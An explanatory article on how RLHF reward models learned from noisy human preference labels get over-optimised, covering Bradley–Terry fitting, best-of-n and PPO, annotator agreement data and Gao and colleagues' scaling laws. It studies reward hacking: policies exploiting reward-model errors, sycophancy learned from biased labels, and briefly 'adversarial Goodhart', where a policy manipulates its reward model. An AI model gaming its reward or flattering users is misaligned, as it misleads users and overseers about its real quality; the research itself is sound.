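# Over-optimisation of learned reward models when preference feedback is noisy

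## How a reward model is learned from preferences and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was an important early example, and variations of the method became standard for chat assistants.

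The reward model's score is an estimate learned from a finite number of human labels, some of them wrong. Training that raises the score will also favour answers that the reward model overrates. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. How much of this is due to label noise is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one, and both parts depend on the details of the pipeline.

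### From answers to scores

The process usually starts with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating demonstrations. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy π(y | x), a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. Developers keep a frozen copy, the reference policy π_ref, to measure later changes against. They sample two answers to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better. The annotator's choice is a preference label.

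A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One participant asked who the president of South Africa was. The first answer was "Jacob Zuma". The second named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred it. The label records only which answer the participant preferred, not how much better it was or whether the name or the advice decided the choice. Developers accept such limited information because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the aim is something like tone or politeness.

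Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how labels come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a true reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / τ ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function and τ is the noise scale. With a reward gap of 1 and τ = 1, the better answer wins with probability σ(1), about 0.73, so roughly 27 per cent of labels are wrong. This share is the flip rate, ε. For the same pair, the flip rate is about 12 per cent at τ = 0.5 and 42 per cent at τ = 3, close to the 50 per cent expected from random labels. Liu and colleagues describe an equivalent version that multiplies the gap by a reliability number for each annotator, equal to 1/τ.

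The reward model itself is typically a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r̂(x, y). Training adjusts it to minimise the average, over all labels, of the logistic loss

−log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l the other one. If the network already scores y_w one point higher, the loss on that label is 0.31. If it scores y_w one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Suppose many annotators judge one pair and 73 per cent of them choose the same answer. The two pulls then balance at a learned gap of 1, and in general at log(p / (1 − p)) for a share p.

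The standard form of this loss omits the noise scale τ by setting it to 1. A well-fitted network therefore learns the true reward gap divided by τ, so doubling τ halves the learned gaps.

Preference labels also leave the absolute level of the scores undetermined. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the differences between scores nor the preference probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions produce the same distribution of labels if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons within prompts cannot establish that a 4 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. Researchers fix the zero point by convention, for instance by shifting the scores until the starting model's average is zero. This ambiguity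 does no harm in training, since the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

Developers use the reward model's score as a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality they care about. They can raise this score by changing the language model's weights or by filtering its output.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The usual objective is to maximise

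E[ r̂(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence is the average, over answers that the new policy produces, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers of roughly the kind the reference policy gives, and nobody has checked its scores on very different ones.

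This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy reweights each answer's probability under the reference policy exponentially by its score. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With λ = 1, the optimal policy favours that answer by 2.7 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Under a weak penalty, the policy therefore almost always chooses the higher-scoring answer even when the difference in score is modest, whether that difference reflects quality or a mistake in the reward model.

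Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers approximate the solution. One common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues removed the need for a separate reward model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They solved the formula for the reward, which gives λ · log( π* / π_ref ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and put that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The extra term cancels, so the policy can learn directly from the labels. DPO still implicitly fits a reward function to the same noisy labels, and researchers have since found over-optimisation there too.

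Best-of-n leaves the weights alone. The developer samples n answers from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. This too amounts to a new policy, and the textbook formula for its distance from the reference is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If we rank all possible answers by score, one random sample corresponds to a uniform draw u between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning draws gives the formula. For n = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 1,000 it is about 5.9, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

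Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as an equality, is an upper bound, and that the gap can be large. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Even if the policy always picks the better output, it is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long free-text answers the formula is a good approximation, because n samples will hardly ever contain the same answer twice. On tasks with very short answers it can overstate how far the policy has moved.

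### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied this adage to reward models, where the proxy reward is a measure of answer quality. Over-optimisation occurs when optimising the proxy further lowers true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses nearly the same definition.

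Over-optimisation differs from over-fitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but the gains do not carry over to new data. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes over-optimisation as optimising too hard against a training signal that is at best correlated with what people want. Collecting more prompts to train the policy on would not fix that signal.

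True quality can keep rising under optimisation even when the proxy score is noisy. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score raises expected true quality and expected noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average, with noise accounting for the other point. True quality therefore still rises, on average, with every increase in the proxy. In their experiments, however, it rose and then fell. They concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or something besides independent noise was at work. The effect of label noise therefore depends on the kind of reward error it produces, as well as the amount.

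Where a reward model makes errors also matters. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can predict held-out labels well and still fail as a target, because optimisation moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent among those the annotators labelled. The policy then learns to produce whichever of these answers the reward model badly overrates. The results include repetitive or long-winded text that scores well but that people dislike.

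### Where learned rewards remain in use

One way to avoid the problem is not to use a learned reward. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution or run code against tests, and developers now train on such verifiable rewards wherever they can. For example, the reinforcement-learning data for the coding model Mellum 2 contains only prompts whose answers can be checked automatically. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoided a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

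Most answers from a chat assistant cannot be checked by rules. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a reward model trained on pairwise preferences for tasks that cannot be verified. This reward model is a language model that reasons before it judges. It compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and the developers convert its confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate, so the method still relies on the 1952 assumption. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models and has the language model grade answers against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. This greatly reduces the number of human labels, but the grader is still a learned judge, and the claim that its scoring is highly robust comes from the developer.

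Automatic checks do not seem able to replace reward models entirely. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares verifiers with reward models under a single training recipe. Improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and performance with a verifier levelled off whatever the training prompts. On mathematics and code, training on chat prompts with a reward model nearly matched training on mathematics prompts with a verifier. The experiments used small open models, so the results may not hold for the largest systems. They agree with the judgement of Liu and colleagues that verifiable rewards complement preference learning rather than replace it.

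### Why labels depart from quality

Annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Their labels can fail to pick the better answer for several reasons, which affect a reward model in quite different ways.

The simplest labelling error is a slip, where the annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. Slips happen even when one answer is far better, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors become very rare as the reward gap grows. At a gap of 5 with τ = 1, it predicts fewer than 1 wrong label in 100. If annotators also reverse 1 label in 20 by accident, about 5.6 per cent of the labels on that pair will be wrong, and the gap that best fits them is 2.8. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but it understates how much worse the bad one is.

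When two answers are nearly equal in worth, more labels are wrong, but each wrong label does less damage. If the gap between the answers is a tenth of the noise scale, the better one wins 52.5 per cent of the time, so almost half the labels are wrong. The Bradley–Terry model describes this case correctly and the errors average out, but it takes around 1,600 labels on that one pair before the better answer's lead over 50 per cent exceeds two standard errors.

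Disagreement between people is harder to call error. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators firmly prefer short answers and 40 per cent firmly prefer detailed ones. Their pooled labels give short answers a learned reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which is a mild preference that none of them holds. Optimisation amplifies it. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both kinds of answer equally often, the optimal policy gives short answers 98 per cent of the time. More labels would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely. Someone has to decide whose preferences the reward should represent, and Liu and colleagues treat that choice as the central statistical difficulty with mixed feedback.

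Systematic error is labelling error that favours the same feature each time. Lambert gives the example that it can lead to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. If annotators treat agreement with the user as worth an extra half point of quality, and τ is 1, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will also give agreeable answers an extra half point. At λ = 0.1, that bonus alone multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by about 150. Held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the error because they contain it too.

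## How noisy published preference data are

Researchers cannot measure the flip rate directly from a preference dataset, because the data do not record which answer was really better. They instead report how often two people agree about the same pair, or how many labels a program flags as suspicious. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiles such figures and puts the share of noisy pairs at 20 to 40 per cent, a range that mixes several kinds of measurement.

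Later papers most often quote figures from two early datasets. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). Anthropic released the HH-RLHF dataset with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes an average agreement of about 63 per cent between these crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.

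*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted the pairs on which annotators favoured opposite answers, excluding those where no annotator had more than a slight preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability, on five datasets. Cleanlab flagged between 1 and 48 per cent of the samples.

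| Dataset | Published figure | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 72% agreement | Two labellers judge the same pair | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| TL;DR | 73% agreement (±3) | Labeller compared with OpenAI researcher | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| HH-RLHF | about 63% agreement | Crowdworker compared with Anthropic researcher | Wang and colleagues |
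| HH-RLHF | 39% flagged | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 6% flagged | Cleanlab, on scores from an AI judge | Pan and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | 19–37% "noise" | Apparently 100 minus the agreement rate | Gao, Alon and Metzler |
| MultiPref | 39% in conflict | Four annotators per pair | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | 24% in conflict | Three to five annotators per pair | Zhang and colleagues |

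These percentages cannot be ranked. The share of pairs in conflict, for example, grows with the number of annotators. If each annotator independently errs on 16 per cent of pairs, two annotators disagree on 27 per cent, and a group of four has at least one dissenter on 50 per cent.

Cleanlab's 39 per cent figure for HH-RLHF is best read as a warning about the data and not as a flip rate. The program seems to have judged answers one at a time, since the 321,600 samples are twice the number of training pairs. Papers nevertheless tend to read the figure as a share of pairs. Whether an answer won depends on its rival. Suppose every label is correct and both answers in each pair come at random from the same range of quality. An answer from the bottom half then wins a quarter of the time, and one from the top half loses a quarter of the time. A classifier that measured quality perfectly but could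 not see the rival answer would therefore predict the wrong outcome for 25 per cent of answers, even though every label is correct. The low figure for UltraFeedback fits this explanation, since its labels are scores for individual answers.

### From agreement to error

Agreement does give an error rate if we make some strong assumptions. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and two annotators each pick it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

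A = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for the flip rate ε = 1 − p gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 73 per cent then implies an error rate of about 16 per cent, and agreement of 63 per cent implies about 25 per cent. The error rate is well below the disagreement rate because either person's error can cause a disagreement.

When one of the two annotators is an expert, the estimated error rate depends on how accurate we assume the expert is. If Anthropic's researchers were never wrong, their 63 per cent agreement with crowdworkers would mean that 37 per cent of the crowdworkers' labels were errors. If the researchers were only as accurate as the crowdworkers, the figure would be 25 per cent. Gao, Alon and Metzler appear to assume throughout that the expert is never wrong. Their upper figure for MT-Bench, 37 per cent, is exactly 100 per cent minus the 63 per cent human agreement that Feng,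 Wang and colleagues (2025) quote for that benchmark in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*

OpenAI's data allow a rough test of the two assumptions. On pairs with enough shared labels, a single labeller agreed with researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77 per cent of the time. If labellers and researchers are equally accurate and err independently, the formula implies that each is right 83 per cent of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92 per cent of the time and would agree with a researcher on 78 per cent of pairs. If the researchers were always right, the majority would agree with them on 81 per cent. The observed 77 per cent is closer to the 78 per cent predicted for equal accuracy. On another set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time (±2), while researchers agreed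 with each other only 73 per cent of the time (±4), so there is little reason to treat the researchers' choices as the truth.

### Shared mistakes and different wants

The conversion underestimates error when annotators make the same mistakes. For example, annotators might all pick the worse answer on 10 per cent of pairs, perhaps because it is longer. For overall agreement to be 73 per cent, they must agree on 70 per cent of the remaining pairs, which implies an error rate of 18 per cent on those pairs. The total error rate is then about 27 per cent, but the formula gives 16. If annotators shared every error, they would agree on every pair and the formula would give an error rate of zero.

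When annotators prefer different things, by contrast, the estimate is too high. In the earlier example, where annotators split 60–40 between short and detailed answers, two chosen at random agree 52 per cent of the time. The formula then gives a flip rate of 40 per cent, even though no annotator made a mistake.

Annotators often seem to disagree for reasons other than error. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and recorded the likely causes, allowing several for each pair. Length contributed to 38 per cent of the conflicts in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Prompts open to more than one reading contributed to about a fifth in each. Errors in the answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14 and 24 per cent respectively. The samples were small, and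 a study of disagreements cannot find mistakes that all the annotators shared, but the results are evidence against treating every minority vote as an error.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65 per cent of pairs when asked for one overall preference, 69.00 per cent when asked only about helpfulness, and 66.53 per cent when asked only about safety. Part of the apparent noise in overall labels is therefore disagreement about how to weigh one quality against another.

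In other cases, the annotator may have no preference for the label to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that form during the task, to responses with no preference behind them. Annotators with no preference still choose an answer, and the dataset stores that choice like any other label. The paper also notes that the field has no tools yet for telling where on the spectrum a given label falls.

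### How noise varies from pair to pair

Even where one answer is better, some pairs are much harder than others. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time when they compared a model's summary with one by a person. On two samples from a single trained policy, they agreed only about 65 per cent of the time. The formula puts their error at 11 per cent on the easier comparisons and 23 per cent on the harder ones. Agreement reached about 95 per cent where they had discussed the comparisons, which suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights that a second look could settle. (The formula no longer applies there, since people who have talked are not independent.)

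HH-RLHF shows the same pattern across a range of difficulty. Anthropic grouped held-out pairs by the gap between the reward model's two scores and checked how often the human label favoured the higher-scored answer. For helpfulness, the results closely followed the Bradley–Terry curve, on which the higher-scored answer wins about 62 per cent of labels at a gap of 0.5 and 88 per cent at a gap of 2. If a quarter of labels were wrong regardless of the pair, the higher-scored answer could win at most 75 per cent at any gap. Anthropic also left out the closest comparisons, keeping only those where the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference.

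Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For individual HH-RLHF pairs, they averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and the rejected answer. In one pair, the user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies asked what kind the user wanted. The average gap was 0.003. In another, the user asked for a singer's home address. One reply refused and the other offered an address, and the average gap was 9.16.

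They then had GPT-4 relabel validation pairs in groups of 500. Its labels matched the human labels on 95.6 per cent of the pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4 per cent of those with gaps near zero, and only 16.4 per cent of those where the reward models scored the rejected answer furthest above the chosen one. Most human labels in that last group are probably wrong even though the answers are not close, so closeness does not explain all the noise. But GPT-4 also makes mistakes, and sorting pairs by how well the reward models' scores agree with the human labels is bound to group suspect labels at one end.

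About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap. This matches the 25 per cent error implied by Anthropic's agreement rate, but the two figures measure different things, so the match doesn't confirm either. Reward models trained on the same labels can also learn the same mistakes.

Variation between pairs also undermines the conversion from agreement to error. If ε differs from pair to pair, with mean ε̄, average agreement is

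A = 1 − 2ε̄(1 − ε̄) + 2·Var(ε).

The variance term raises agreement, so a calculation that ignores it underestimates the error rate. Suppose annotators mislabel 2 per cent of one half of the pairs and 45 per cent of the other. Overall agreement is 73 per cent, the same as with a uniform 16 per cent error rate, but the average error rate is 23.5 per cent. Error rates in OpenAI's summary data cannot differ quite this sharply between pairs, because taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement by 5 points, and with this mixture it would have raised it by only about 1.

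A single flip rate for that dataset would make the labels in its easy half look less reliable than they are and those in its hard half look more reliable. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to correction methods that assume one noise rate for all samples. In its example, one user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one of the two answers says 2 PM, so hardly any annotator would choose wrongly. Another user gets a practical answer and a sympathetic one, and reasonable annotators disagree about which is better.

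### Labels from AI judges

When a language model does the comparing, researchers can ask it the same question many times to separate its random variation from its other faults. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models 29 deliberately close pairs, 50 times each, with the order of the answers randomised. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The median was 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, but the rate exceeded 20 per cent on more than a quarter of the questions and reached 56 per cent on one, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie. The average again describes few of the questions. Consistent verdicts are also not necessarily accurate, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would give the same verdict every time.

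Feng and colleagues tested whether verdicts change when the order of the answers is swapped. The easy pairs came from six models of very different ability and the hard pairs from a single model, as in reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 per cent of easy pairs and 25 per cent of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14 and 44 per cent. All 13 general-purpose models tested were less consistent on hard pairs than on easy ones. These were models of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Graduate students judging a sample of the questions were inconsistent on 14.5 and 33 per cent, but a different student judged each order, which made the test harsher for them.

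AI judges also disagree with one another. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of advertising in chatbot answers, average agreement between pairs of judges was about 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human raters can be less consistent than an AI judge, however. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 assistant responses. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58 on a similar scale, while individual workers agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. An AI label may therefore be less noisy than one crowdworker's label, at least for ratings of this kind.

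Adding AI judges removes only the errors they do not share. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority verdict of 17 judges differed from the reference labels on 34 per cent of items from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. If each judge were right 70 per cent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be wrong on only about 4 per cent. Some of the difference must come from noise in the human votes. But a panel of the same size was also wrong on 23 per cent of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers, where differences in taste cannot explain the errors.

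## Over-optimisation with error-free labels

Even when every label is correct, a reward model can be inaccurate because it is too small to represent people's preferences or has too few comparisons to learn them from. To see how much over-optimisation remains in that case, researchers need a measure of true quality that they can use as often as they like. Gao and colleagues built one in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human annotators.

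### A reward model in place of annotators

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had already reported similar experiments with human labels. Anthropic split its comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each, then trained policies against one reward model and checked their answers with the other. Training became less robust at higher scores, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Anthropic did not consider the experiments conclusive, because the two reward models might fail in the same ways.

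Gao and colleagues treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward, as the truth. Their main policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of answers, and the researchers always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

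The flip rate in these data is zero, even for pairs that are almost tied. This is the limit of the Bradley–Terry model as the noise scale τ goes to zero. The researchers also tried drawing labels at random, but the results were noisier.

Error-free labels do not determine the scale of the learned scores. If the same answer always wins, its probability of winning, p, is 1, and the best-fitting reward gap, log(p / (1 − p)), is infinite. The researchers therefore rescaled the proxy scores afterwards, using validation labels that recorded the gold model's confidence. They also shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of one. None of these changes affects which answer best-of-n selects.

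The design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model overrates long answers, they count as good. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, and the researchers warned that correlations between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings.

They optimised against each proxy by best-of-n and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each answer in a batch, a further network predicts the score to expect, and the difference between the actual and the expected score is the advantage, A. Training makes the tokens (word pieces) of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. To stop one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO maximises the average of

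min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ),

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and clip cuts ρ off at the two limits. With c = 0.2, there is no further benefit in making a token from a good answer more than 20 per cent likelier. The policy then writes new answers and the process repeats, so many small steps can still take it far from the reference policy. Except in one set of runs, the researchers used no KL penalty.

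One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

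### The two fitted laws

On average, the gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the starting policy. For best-of-n they found

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes the later loss.

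Best-of-n sampling motivates the square root. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of n draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the score grows roughly in proportion to √KL. Anthropic had also seen an approximately linear relationship between score and √KL during reinforcement learning.

To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, to zero. This gives

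d* = α / (2β), with a gold reward of α² / (4β).

(α/2β is the distance at which the gold score peaks, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 150 samples. If a better reward model halves β, the peak doubles to 2, but reaching it takes 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Best-of-n with a good reward model may therefore require an impractical number of samples long before over-optimisation sets in.

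For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak of height βd* at d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the decline after it is gentler than for best-of-n. If both laws held indefinitely, best-of-n would lose its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its own peak, and reinforcement learning would do so at about 7.4 times that of its own.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the new results agreed with the law. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker, because they chose its form after trying several on the available data and then checked how well fits to the early part of each curve predicted the rest. The reinforcement-learning law also cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) avoids that problem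 but extrapolated substantially worse.

The two methods are hard to compare at equal KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, so KL measures how far the policy has moved and only indirectly how much it has exploited the reward model. The methods looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, where reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher gold reward in the end.

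### What changed the peak

Larger reward models did better. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with reward model size, and β fell as size increased. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size and only β changed. A small reward model thus gave much the same initial gain per unit of distance as a large one, but further optimisation stopped helping at a smaller distance.

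More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed no simple rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues tested whether these models needed longer training. Random guessing gives a logistic loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The extra passes did not improve the gold reward either, so the limit was the amount of information in the data. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, but that contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI, and the researchers thought it might be specific to their set-up.

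Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, which suggests that the larger policy did not find the reward model's mistakes much faster. The experiment tested only two sizes, so it provides little evidence about policies many times larger.

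Surprisingly, in runs with different KL penalties, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so it worked like stopping the training early. It gave a higher proxy reward at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The researchers cautioned that this finding could be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy's movement even without an explicit penalty.

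### Why independent noise cannot cause the decline

A short derivation gives the exact shares in which selection divides its gain between true quality and independent noise. Let X be an answer's true quality and Z the reward error, both normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other. The proxy reward is P = X + Z. Now choose a number k so that X − kP is uncorrelated with P. The covariance of X and P is Var(X), and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z), so

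k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Because X and P are jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes X − kP and P independent. The average of X − kP is therefore zero whatever the proxy reward, which means that

E[X | P = p] = kp.

Of every extra point of proxy reward, true quality gets the share k and noise gets the rest.

Suppose X and Z both have a variance of 1 and a developer keeps the best of 100 answers. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5. The standard deviation of the proxy reward is √2, so the winning answer has an expected proxy reward of about 3.5. Half of that, about 1.8, is true quality. With a perfect reward model, the winner's expected true quality would be about 2.5, so noise lowers it by about 0.7, but the winner is still far better than an average answer.

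More noise shrinks the gain further but doesn't reverse it. If the noise variance is 9, the best of 100 has a proxy reward of about 7.9 but a true quality of only 0.8. This is still better than not selecting at all, and the best of 1,000 would have a higher true quality.

True quality does not even have to be normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* plotted the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed towards low scores. As long as the noise is normal and independent of quality, the slope of expected quality against proxy reward equals Var(X | P = p) / Var(Z). A ratio of variances cannot be negative, so selecting harder never lowers expected quality. (Reward error with a heavy tail, where extreme values are much more common, can behave differently.)

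### Errors away from the training data

Noise of this kind cannot explain the decline, so Gao and colleagues used a taxonomy of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. The taxonomy calls selection on noise "regressional" Goodhart. It makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, and the researchers interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the size of this effect.

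They attribute the decline mainly to "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model that has learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. On this interpretation, β measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, which would explain why larger models had a smaller β.

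A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer, for example, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. This is called "causal" Goodhart, and the researchers expected its effect in their data to look much like that of selection on noise. They thought the models of 2022 were not capable of "adversarial" Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model, and warned that their laws might break down once policies were. The experiment did not measure these mechanisms separately, and two coefficients cannot show how much each contributed.

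A small calculation shows how rare errors can reverse the gain. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality for ordinary answers, whose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One answer in 1,000 is of a kind the reward model never saw in training. It has a true quality of −3 but a proxy reward of 6. The table compares best-of-n in this case with the earlier example of independent noise.

| Samples (n) | Proxy reward, independent noise | True quality, independent noise | Proxy reward, rare overrated answers | True quality, rare overrated answers |
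|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 | −0.7 |

At n = 100, the reward model with rare errors is the better of the two. At n = 1,000, the sample contains at least one overrated answer 63 per cent of the time, and an overrated answer then always gets the highest score. A validation set drawn from the same policy would hardly reveal the problem, because 999 answers in 1,000 have exactly the right score.

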